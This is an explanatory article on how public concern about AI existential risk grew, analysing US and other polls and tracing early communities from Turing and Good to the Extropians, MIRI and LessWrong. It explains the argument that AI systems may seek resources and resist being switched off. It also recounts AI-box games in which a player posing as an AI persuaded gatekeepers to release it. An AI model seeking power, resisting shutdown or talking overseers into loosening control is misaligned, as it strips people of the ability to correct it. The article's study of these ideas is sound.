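# Public awareness of AI risk: how concern about advanced AI moved from small groups to the general public

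## What public attention to AI risk consists of

Public awareness of AI risk is the extent to which people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) know and worry about the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control or end human life. Advanced AI here means existing or expected systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. Researchers call the most serious form of the danger existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For decades a few researchers, philosophers and online communities discussed it mostly with each other. By autumn 2026 national pollsters were asking about it, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This figure measures what people believe and can't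 show whether the danger is real.

### The danger, and the worries next to it

The argument that advanced AI is dangerous starts from the fact that developers train a modern AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do afterwards. Training can therefore leave a system with goals that differ from the ones its developers intended, which is called misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, gives a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. But resources, freedom of action and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well enough has reason to secure them,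 and the people who might switch it off are then an obstacle. If the system outmatches those people, they may never get control back.

An AI system could gather resources and keep its options open without malice, or desire in the human sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain, which might do both simply because that is an effective way to run a supply chain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that rivalry between the United States and China could override people's reluctance to release a system they could not control, since each side would be tempted to cut safety work to finish first.

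Many informed people reject the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out its premises: that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, and that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe. A critic needs to refute only one of these. Bengio and colleagues report that some sceptics think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, and that others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Even a capable system would pose this danger only if it also tended to undermine control and people had put it in a setting where it could.

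Much of what people dislike about AI, such as job losses, scams and bias, is separate from the risk of losing control of it. Software that replaces a firm's translators or clones a voice for a fraudster does what its owner wants. A hiring program that is biased against women has a serious defect, but its owner can turn it off. Bengio and colleagues classify scams as malicious use, unemployment as a systemic risk and loss of control as a malfunction. They left bias out of the 2026 edition of their report when they narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability. Pollsters also ask about some of these worries separately. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers think technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year, but this figure doesn't measure concern about extinction. In a Quinnipiac University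 Poll survey, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

The categories sometimes overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that loss of control can be intentional, because somebody may deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Survey respondents also mix the categories. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver from rural Minnesota says his main concern about AI is job losses, including his own, and then mentions *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to kill everyone. The word "control" is especially ambiguous. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, lists loss of control among the main public worries but describes existential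 risk as less widely shared, so many people who want AI "under control" must be worried about something less severe than human extinction.

### Awareness, concern and salience

Awareness means knowing that a claim of danger exists and being able to connect AI with that danger. Concern means telling an interviewer, when asked, that the danger worries you. Salience is how highly people rank an issue against others when they choose or vote.

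The three need different questions. The most demanding test of awareness is an open question that does not mention AI, because a respondent who names AI anyway shows unprompted awareness. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies public awareness of AI risk, has asked samples of about 300 American adults to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years. Answers such as "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The organisation's latest write-up calls the method rough, notes that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and puts less weight on any single result than on the rise over time.

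Suppose an interviewer asks Carol, an invented respondent who works as a bookkeeper in Ohio, to name three things that could wipe out humanity. She names nuclear war, a new virus and AI, which she once heard a podcast about, so she is aware of AI risk without being prompted. She says the possibility worries her "somewhat", which counts as concern. When asked which issues will decide her vote in November, she names her health insurance, then grocery prices. She doesn't know where either candidate for Congress stands on AI and doesn't plan to find out. Her concern is genuine, but AI risk has almost no salience for her vote, and a campaign manager who saw only her answer about worry would badly misread her.

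People can also be aware of the risk without being concerned, like a software engineer who knows the argument thoroughly and thinks it silly. Others may never have linked AI with extinction but say they are "very concerned" when an interviewer asks, because the question mentions the possibility. That probably explains part of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 34% who named AI in the Observatory's latest round. The Observatory's test is also stricter than a measure of awareness needs to be, since it counts respondents as unaware if they know the AI argument well but would rank AI fourth, behind threats such as an asteroid.

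*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, draws a similar distinction in psychological terms. What people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. The vast majority of the questions in a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023 covered what people think, meaning their knowledge, beliefs and evaluations. There is therefore less evidence about how people will act on their worry than the number of published polls suggests.

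### Fringe and mainstream

A view is fringe when people lose reputation for stating it and few institutions repeat it, and mainstream when neither is true. These labels are easy to dispute, because people who hold an unpopular view like to think it is spreading and its opponents like to think it isn't, but anyone can check the following signs.

1. The share of people who name the danger unprompted. A series is worth far more than a single survey here, provided the pollster keeps the wording and the counting rule the same from one round to the next.

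2. The share of news coverage that mentions it. Researchers can count the articles that refer to extinction or loss of control and divide by a total, and the choice of total matters a good deal. If product launches and share prices fill the papers, the danger's share of all AI coverage can fall in a year when the number of articles about it doubles.

3. Whether elected politicians repeat it. Bills and speeches leave a record, which makes this the easiest sign to verify. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that America should lead the AI race, as Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported. A politician who argues against a ban shows that the subject has reached his desk, though he should not count as someone who repeats the warning.

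4. What it costs a professional to say it. No survey measures this well. The indirect evidence is whether people who state the view keep their posts and grants, and whether official documents will carry it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, whose report gives loss of control a section of its own, so an AI researcher can now discuss the matter in very respectable company. Professions differ, however. In international relations, Rendall and colleagues complain, scholars have written overwhelmingly about "narrow" AI, the kind that does one sort of task. That may reflect a penalty for speculation or just habit, and neglect alone cannot tell the two apart.

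5. Its rank among voters' issues. Gallup has for about 90 years asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek news report on the pollster's first worldwide survey of national priorities, traces the question's value to its open form: people answer in their own words. A closed list can only rank what the pollster put on it. The trend chart of national problems in Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), updated that April, follows thirteen of them, from inflation to unemployment, and AI is not one.

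An idea can pass some of these tests while failing others. In October 2026, even leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems were calling for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times. This suggests that an executive could voice the worry without ruining a career, and by that test the idea had moved a long way towards the mainstream. Yet when Gallup asked voters about the coming midterm elections, their top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

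People become aware of AI risk at different times, so no single date marks the idea's arrival for everyone. People who work in AI laboratories may hear the argument from colleagues years before it appears in a newspaper. Investors have reason to pay attention when it could affect returns or regulation, and journalists usually want an event or a prominent speaker to build a story around. Even members of the same group can differ. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both wealthy from technology, were funding early work on the problem in the 2000s, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, whereas Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was still dismissing such fears in 2017. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among the American public has risen since 2023 for liberals but hardly changed for conservatives.

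### Attention to risk and attention to investment

AI investment, the money that companies and their backers put into chips, data centres and AI firms, also attracts public attention. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres alone. Most people encounter that spending through share prices, electricity bills or planning disputes. The Los Angeles Times reported that data centres had become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms. A voter who opposes a data centre because of its noise and power demand may never have heard of misalignment, so a rise in such opposition is weak evidence that fear of extinction is spreading.

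Concern about AI investments is easy to confuse with concern about human survival, because fund managers use "AI risk" to mean the chance of losing money on AI. A researcher who counts that phrase in the financial press will therefore pick up articles about overpriced shares along with articles about human survival. The same news can also lead readers to different concerns. Record spending on AI may persuade one reader that very powerful systems are close and another that a bubble is about to burst, and the second reader will probably worry about a pension before worrying about human survival.

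Spending on AI and the danger from it are connected, whether or not people notice. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI attracts more investment, which pays for more and better hardware, which improves AI. Someone who accepts the argument about loss of control therefore has a reason to follow AI spending. But a poll about data centres will not show whether respondents have made that connection unless the pollster asks about it.

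### The stages in outline

From the 1950s onward, a few founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, raised the possibility that machines might escape human control, an idea already familiar from fiction. In the 2000s, small organisations formed to work on the problem. In 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking issued public warnings. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes a period of explosive public interest that included 2022–23, when ChatGPT was released, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and the first international summit on AI safety took place. By 2026, the possibility that AI could evade human control had become a pressing concern for many Americans and an issue in national politics.

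## How many people see AI as a threat to human survival

Three surveys between August and October 2026 put the share of Americans who see AI as a threat to human survival at 34%, 73% and 33%. The pollsters asked different questions, and public opinion can't have swung that far in a couple of months. Few people have thought about the subject for long, so a change of wording can move the answer by tens of points.

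### The open question

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports answers to an open question, which asks respondents to name three likely causes of human extinction without suggesting any. In December 2022, 7% named AI. The share was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest round. The write-up dates that round only as "today", but it refers to the summer of 2026 in retrospect and was online by 30 August, so the round probably took place that month.

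The Observatory recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people take paid studies, and accepted only adults who lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. Each round had about 300 people, so the rise from 24% to 34% during 2026 was an increase from about 72 to about 102 people who typed "AI", "robots" or something similar.

Some respondents contradicted themselves, but Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 round, was confident that awareness was rising. He added "We're not there yet", meaning that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely. The remark suggests that he wants the number to rise. That is no reason to distrust the count, but someone at the organisation has to decide whether an answer such as "machines take over" refers to AI, and with 300 respondents, every three such decisions move the result by one percentage point.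 The Observatory shares its data on request.

### What 300 respondents can show

If a pollster questions *n* people drawn at random from the whole population and a share *p* of them give a certain answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The true share lies within that margin of the poll's result in 95 out of 100 such samples. With 300 respondents, the margin is 5.4 percentage points for a result of 34% and 4.8 points for a result of 24%.

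The margin of error for a change between two rounds is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the rise from 24% to 34%, it is 7.2 points. The measured rise of ten points is larger than that, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred tries. The true rise could still be anywhere from about three to seventeen points.

The same arithmetic for all four intervals gives the following picture.

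| Interval | Rise in points | Margin on the rise | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 5 | ±4.7 | 1.25 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | ±5.5 | 0.25 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 9 | ±6.3 | 0.45 |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | 10 | ±7.2 | 1.25 |

Awareness rose as fast in 2026 as it did in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and three to five times as fast as in the years between. The full title of the Observatory's write-up includes "the curve is steepening", but the text describes the faster rate as somewhat speculative. That caution is fair, because the monthly rate in 2026 was 0.8 points higher than in the interval before, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points on the difference. There is good evidence that more people named AI in August than in December, but the evidence that the rise has sped up is suggestive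 at best. The slow growth from April 2023 to April 2024 is also uncertain, because the measured rise of three points has a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the actual change could be anything from a small fall to a rise of eight points.

All these margins assume random sampling, which Prolific doesn't use. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) describes how the polling company Ipsos recruits randomly for its KnowledgePanel. Ipsos picks addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list, writes to those households several times, phones some that don't reply, and gives an internet connection and a device to any that lack them. This lets Ipsos calculate a response rate and measure how accurate its results are, which it couldn't do with a panel that people join on their own initiative.

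The five-point margin in the Observatory's series covers how much the result would vary across repeated samples of 300 Prolific members. It doesn't cover the difference between Prolific members and the rest of the country, which could easily be larger. People who take paid online studies have probably read more about AI than the average American, and if so, the national figure is below 34%.

A constant bias in Prolific's sample would distort the percentages but not the trend. However, Prolific's membership may have changed since 2022. AI researchers often use such sites, and people who have spent months being paid to rate chatbots' answers may well think of AI before other threats. Such a change might account for a few points of the rise from 7% to 34%, but it would have to be enormous to account for all 27 points, given a sampling margin of six points.

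### Questions that mention AI

Polls usually find more people worried about AI when they list it as an option than when they give respondents three blank boxes to fill in. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, put a nearly identical open question to 1,452 British adults, also on Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and people checked the results. Nine percent of Britons named AI, while 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. When the polling company YouGov showed Britons a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, 17% chose AI or robots, the same share as chose the bees dying out.

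Some of the gap between such surveys comes from how many answers people gave. Almost everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey filled in all three boxes, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have ticked about two, which should lower YouGov's percentages. Climate change is indeed lower in YouGov's survey, at 38% compared with 58%, but AI's share is nearly twice as high. Nuclear war's share is also higher, though that comparison is less reliable because Rethink Priorities separately counted people who wrote only "war".

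Rethink Priorities offers two explanations and calls both speculative. People may not connect AI with extinction until a pollster mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet because it sounds silly, until seeing AI on a printed list reassures them that the answer is respectable. If the second explanation is right, some of the rise in the Observatory's series could come from people feeling less embarrassed, with no change in their private beliefs. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations. An earlier Rethink Priorities poll tried to measure the embarrassment by asking Americans what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, while only 9% said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have been attributing to others a view they were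 embarrassed to admit, or they may just be bad at guessing percentages.

That poll dates from April 2023, when several organisations asked Americans about the same danger within weeks of each other. Rethink Priorities questioned 2,444 adults and compared its results with those of a recent YouGov poll. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023) reports that Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 in May. With the Observatory's round that April, this makes seven measurements of similar beliefs.

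| What pollsters asked Americans in spring 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list | 4% chose AI | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | 9% said moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| List three likely causes of extinction within 100 years | 12% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | 22% said moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
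| How likely is AI to cause extinction, with no time limit? | 44% said somewhat or very likely | YouGov, in Rethink Priorities |
| How concerned are you that AI might end the human race? | 46% said somewhat or very | YouGov, in Rethink Priorities |
| Is AI a threat to humanity's future? | 61% agreed | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Hill |

The 4% includes only respondents who thought AI was a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear war, which 42% chose. Respondents in the 61% only had to agree with a pollster's statement, and survey researchers have known for decades that many people agree with statements more or less out of politeness. A "threat to humanity's future" can also mean many things short of extinction, including mass unemployment.

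The time limit in the question also affects the answers. When Rethink Priorities extended the period from ten years to fifty, the share of respondents who saw AI as a threat to human survival more than doubled. YouGov set no limit, so respondents could answer "somewhat likely" even if they thought the danger was centuries away.

Rethink Priorities points out that survey respondents who say they are "concerned" about human extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. To measure anxiety, the organisation asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Fewer than one in ten worried a lot. Nearly half the country could therefore be "concerned" about extinction while few people worried much about AI from day to day.

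Even the description of AI at the start of a question can affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University introduced AI as "computers that can think for themselves", a phrase that brings to mind machines turning on their makers. It found that 41% expected more harm than good and only 9% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities, which didn't use that phrase, found 31% expecting more harm and 48% expecting more good. It also offered more answer options and polled a couple of months later, so the difference can't all be attributed to the phrase.

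Some people also call nearly anything "likely" if a pollster suggests it. YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and a majority thought it likely that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving without ever surpassing human intelligence. The two groups add up to more than the whole sample, so at least a tenth of respondents must have said yes to both. Both could come true, for instance if a malicious government used a fairly unintelligent AI to start a war, but most of these respondents presumably didn't have such a scenario in mind.

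### Three figures from 2026

In a September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The words "could" and "potentially" make it easier to report concern, since even someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can reasonably be concerned about it.

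Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives a sample of 1,202 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 points. The formula above gives 2.8 points for that sample size. Quinnipiac presumably allowed for weighting, which usually makes results less precise. With either margin, sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between 73% and the other two figures.

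In October, Ipsos asked KnowledgePanel members for ABC News and the Washington Post to rate possible consequences of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, the lowest figure for any danger on the list. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of growing economic inequality. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, with a margin of error of two points, or 2.8 on questions that only half of them answered, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Of the three surveys, this one's percentages best represent the whole country.

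Suppose that Frank, an invented retired electrician in Arizona, takes all three surveys. When the Observatory asks for three causes of extinction, he writes nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, and so counts as unaware of the danger from AI. When Quinnipiac asks whether he is concerned about future AI, he remembers a news item about AI agents breaking into a company's computers and says "somewhat". When Ipsos asks how high the risk of human extinction is, he thinks it is a real possibility but finds "high" too strong, so he picks a lower answer. His answers are consistent, yet he is counted in Quinnipiac's 73% and not in the 34% or the 33% from the other two surveys.

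Another respondent might put AI third on her list because she needs a third item, while believing that humanity will be around for a very long time. The Observatory would still count her as aware under its definition. Rethink Priorities notes of its own British survey that this type of question shows what people regard as a possible cause of extinction, but not how likely they think it is.

A pollster can also get a high or a low number from the same set of answers, depending on which ones are counted. Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September whether AI might destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these make 63%, and headlines reported a majority, among them The Express Tribune's *Majority of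 Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Leaving out those who saw a moderate risk lowers the figure to 37%. Counting only those who thought it almost certain gives 17%, which is perhaps more startling, since it is about one adult in six.

Four measures of concern about AI each come to roughly a third of Americans: 34% name AI unprompted, 33% see a high risk, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 38% told Quinnipiac they are very concerned. The four pollsters questioned different people, so these results don't show whether the third who name AI unprompted are the same third who call the risk high. They may be the same people, with everyone else just being agreeable to pollsters. An inexpensive survey would settle this by asking the same respondents both questions, with the open one first.

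Comparisons across years mislead even more easily when they set one company's wording and sample against another's, and the same two years can then suggest opposite trends. In 2023 YouGov found 18% of Americans very concerned that AI might end the human race, and in 2026 Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned about a threat to survival, which would suggest that fear had doubled. But 44% in the same YouGov poll called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, while *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called it likely in May and June 2026, which would suggest that fear had fallen by more than a third. The Observatory has kept to one question, so its small and imperfect series deserves more attention than its sample size would normally justify.

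The idea that AI could cause human extinction seems to have spread in 2026 without a similar rise in general pessimism about AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March 2026 poll. Through the spring and summer, more and more people in a separate sample named AI as a possible cause of extinction. This is an inference, because the periods overlap only in part and the two samples came from different places.

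### Younger and older people

Recent American surveys mostly find younger adults more worried about AI than older ones. In the ABC News poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern among 2,519 adults in October 2025. Asked to rate how risky AI would be for society on a five-point scale, 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the two highest ratings. The share fell with each age group, to 44.1% of those 65 and over.

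The gap may be growing. Gallup (2026) found that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes, and that the decline was largest among young adults.

These questions are about harm to society in general, and a 22-year-old who can't find a first job has good reason to call AI risky without thinking about extinction. The evidence on extinction itself is older. In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found that the older people were, the less inclined they were to call extinction from AI at all likely. Older respondents were also far more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. That scepticism probably explains a good part of the age difference, because anyone who doubts that machines will outsmart people has little reason to fear losing control of them.

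The oldest group in that poll was nevertheless the most supportive of a pause in some kinds of AI research, perhaps because they saw less to lose from a delay. In a worldwide survey by Ipsos (2026), two in three respondents under 35 said that they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, people aged 26 to 35 were the second most likely to see high risks from AI but the most likely to see large benefits.

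Age made less difference in the same survey than whose risk respondents were rating. While 48.6% put AI in the top two steps of risk for society, 34.7% did so for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. ABC News found a smaller gap, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% calling it bad for them personally. Extinction would include everybody, so a person who fully accepted the argument for it could not consistently rate the risk to society high and the risk to herself low. The answers are consistent with a public that thinks of AI mainly as a source of social problems that will mostly affect other people.

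In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men saw high risks for society. The gap between parties on extinction was wider, with ABC News finding that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk.

### Other countries

The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, asked Australians the same question in 2024 and 2026 about whether AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. In 2024, 52% thought the risks were greater and 45% thought the benefits were. By 2026, those figures were 64% and 34%, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). The trend held across ages, education levels and incomes.

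The Lowy Institute's commentary on the result mentions job losses and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) among the things people have been discussing. Because the question was so broad, the twelve-point shift can't show how many Australians think of human survival when they weigh the risks. But it does make it less likely that American politics alone explains Americans' attitudes to AI.

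Only a few other countries have extinction figures roughly comparable with the American ones, and those figures are older. According to Rethink Priorities, 11% of Dutch respondents named AI in an early round of the Observatory's open question, compared with 7% of Americans at the time. The British survey found 9% in summer 2024, a few months after the Observatory found 15% in the United States. The American samples had only about 300 people, and only the British survey was weighted, so these gaps are weak evidence of which country was more concerned.

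In a January 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India were often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Their review concentrated on North America and Europe, and they caution against applying its findings elsewhere.

People in Asia who feel positive about AI may still fear that it will cause extinction. A parent in Delhi may be delighted with an AI tutor, hope that her son will find work in the industry, and still write "AI" in one of three boxes when asked what could end humanity. Rethink Priorities found a similar combination among Americans in 2023, when more people expected good than harm from AI and 67% thought it at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. An Asian counterpart to the 34% would require asking the same open question in Delhi or Seoul, in the local language, with a rule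 for which words count as AI.

### AI researchers

People who build AI systems know the arguments better than the public does, which makes their answers especially interesting. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey in which a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam read the answers and sorted most of them by hand, after the team found automated methods too crude.

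Of 3,718 researchers, 3.4% (about 126) wrote about existential risk, and 4.0% wrote about alignment and control, which means keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). More researchers also wrote about hype (5.1%) than about existential risk.

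The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and answers about superintelligent systems, people losing their agency to machines and unspecified safety fears arguably belong with existential risk too. Adding all of them brings the total to at most 12%, and less if some answers fall into two categories. Even on this generous count, extinction and loss of control were not the main concern of most of these researchers. The share was about the same in universities as in companies.

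Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", but this goes too far. The UCL team asked researchers for their greatest worry and did not ask whether they were concerned about extinction at all. A researcher who thinks that AI has a one in ten chance of ending civilisation, and that it is certain to flood the next election with lies, may well write about the lies. When Ipsos asked Americans about a list of dangers in October 2026, extinction came last, yet a third of respondents still called the risk high.

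The figures therefore don't show that experts are calmer than the public. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The UCL researchers likewise wrote far more often about what people would do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. Karanam read their answers in the summer of 2025, a year before the incidents and warnings that may have changed public opinion, and some of the researchers might answer differently now.

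## The small communities that held the idea first

For about sixty years, few people took seriously the idea that machines might escape human control, except in fiction. The idea survived because small groups kept discussing it. Keeping such an idea alive takes texts that later readers can find, new people to argue over them, and a place where people can hold the idea without penalty. It also takes money if anyone is to work on it full time. Different groups supplied these at different times, and many of their members were enthusiastic about the machines they worried about.

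### Turing and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) said that computers would probably surpass their inventors' intellects at some point, and that people should then expect "the machines to take control". Khatchadourian (2015) notes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that Turing didn't say whether this would be good or bad. Although the idea had been broadcast to the public, hardly anyone did anything with it for decades.

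Later groups returned most often to a text by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), written in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

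"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", by I. J. Good, opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. An article in Gizmodo observes that people who quote Good almost always leave that sentence out. It makes him an odd founder for a movement that warns against haste, though he did see the danger and had written in 1959 that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who knew him, told the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and that outsiders later studied this one like a Bible.

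AI researchers had little reason to follow up the idea. Their early programs did well in the laboratory but failed at everyday tasks, funders lost patience, and researchers turned to narrower problems such as vision and speech. Talk of superhuman machines then sounded silly, and researchers left the subject to outsiders. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of arguments up to 1993, shows that the main ideas appeared at different times. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz argued that nobody could predict much about the world after machine superintelligence, and in 1979 a book by Pamela McCorduck included Edward Fredkin's thoughts on how hard it would be to control machines smarter than people. No group developed these scattered remarks further.

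### Mailing lists and an institute

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea a name in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which built on Good's argument. He took the word "singularity" from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it for a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote Vinge's warning that one possible consequence was the "physical extinction of the human race".

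In the 1990s the Extropians, who advocated building superintelligence, met on an email list run by the Extropy Institute in California. They were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death, and many were libertarians. According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, their members included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the young, self-taught Eliezer Yudkowsky. In September 1998 the list's members debated the singularity with Vinge for two weeks, including whether humans could understand the beings that came after them (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The archive now holds about 256,000 messages, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

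The list mainly gave its members company. A graduate student who told his supervisor in 1996 that machines would soon outthink humanity risked his reputation, but on the list this was an ordinary opinion, and members could go straight on to arguing about the consequences. They had very little money. Max More, a founder of the movement, recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that Silicon Valley had not yet given millions to the organisations that grew out of it. CryptoCoinsNews reports that Hal Finney, another member, said the list had a policy of "quasi-secrecy" about its archives. That probably made it easier to speculate freely, but it did nothing to spread the idea.

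Two members later founded institutions. Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, initially with the declared purpose of building a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The institute later turned to the dangers of such a system, though Burden and colleagues can't say exactly when, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom, who had introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology millionaire.

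The Singularity Institute contributed mainly through its writing. Yudkowsky tried to work out what goals a superhuman machine should have, and proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The institute dismissed the robot rebellion seen in films as "the stuff of science fiction" and argued that the danger lay in competition for scarce resources. In games held in 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box while a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists three such games, and the gatekeeper released the AI in all three. The results suggest that a determined talker can persuade someone who has agreed to say no, though three games with volunteers are little evidence about real machines.

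Outsiders were not persuaded. In *Our Final Century*, a 2003 book about threats to civilisation, the astrophysicist Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, in which some Christians think God will take the faithful up to heaven. Kurzweil was an optimist who expected people to merge with machines, so Rees was grouping people who welcomed superintelligence with people who feared it. Anyone who wanted to warn about superintelligence therefore had to answer for the enthusiasts as well.

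### Blogs, recruits and donors

In November 2006 Hanson started a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, on which Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning and its typical errors. In late 2008 the two debated there at length whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would outrun everyone else. In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a discussion site built on his posts. Most of its readers came to learn how to think better, and AI was one subject among many. The Singularity Institute reported that year that LessWrong was a key source of recruits, since many participants in the institute's fellowship programme had first heard of it there.

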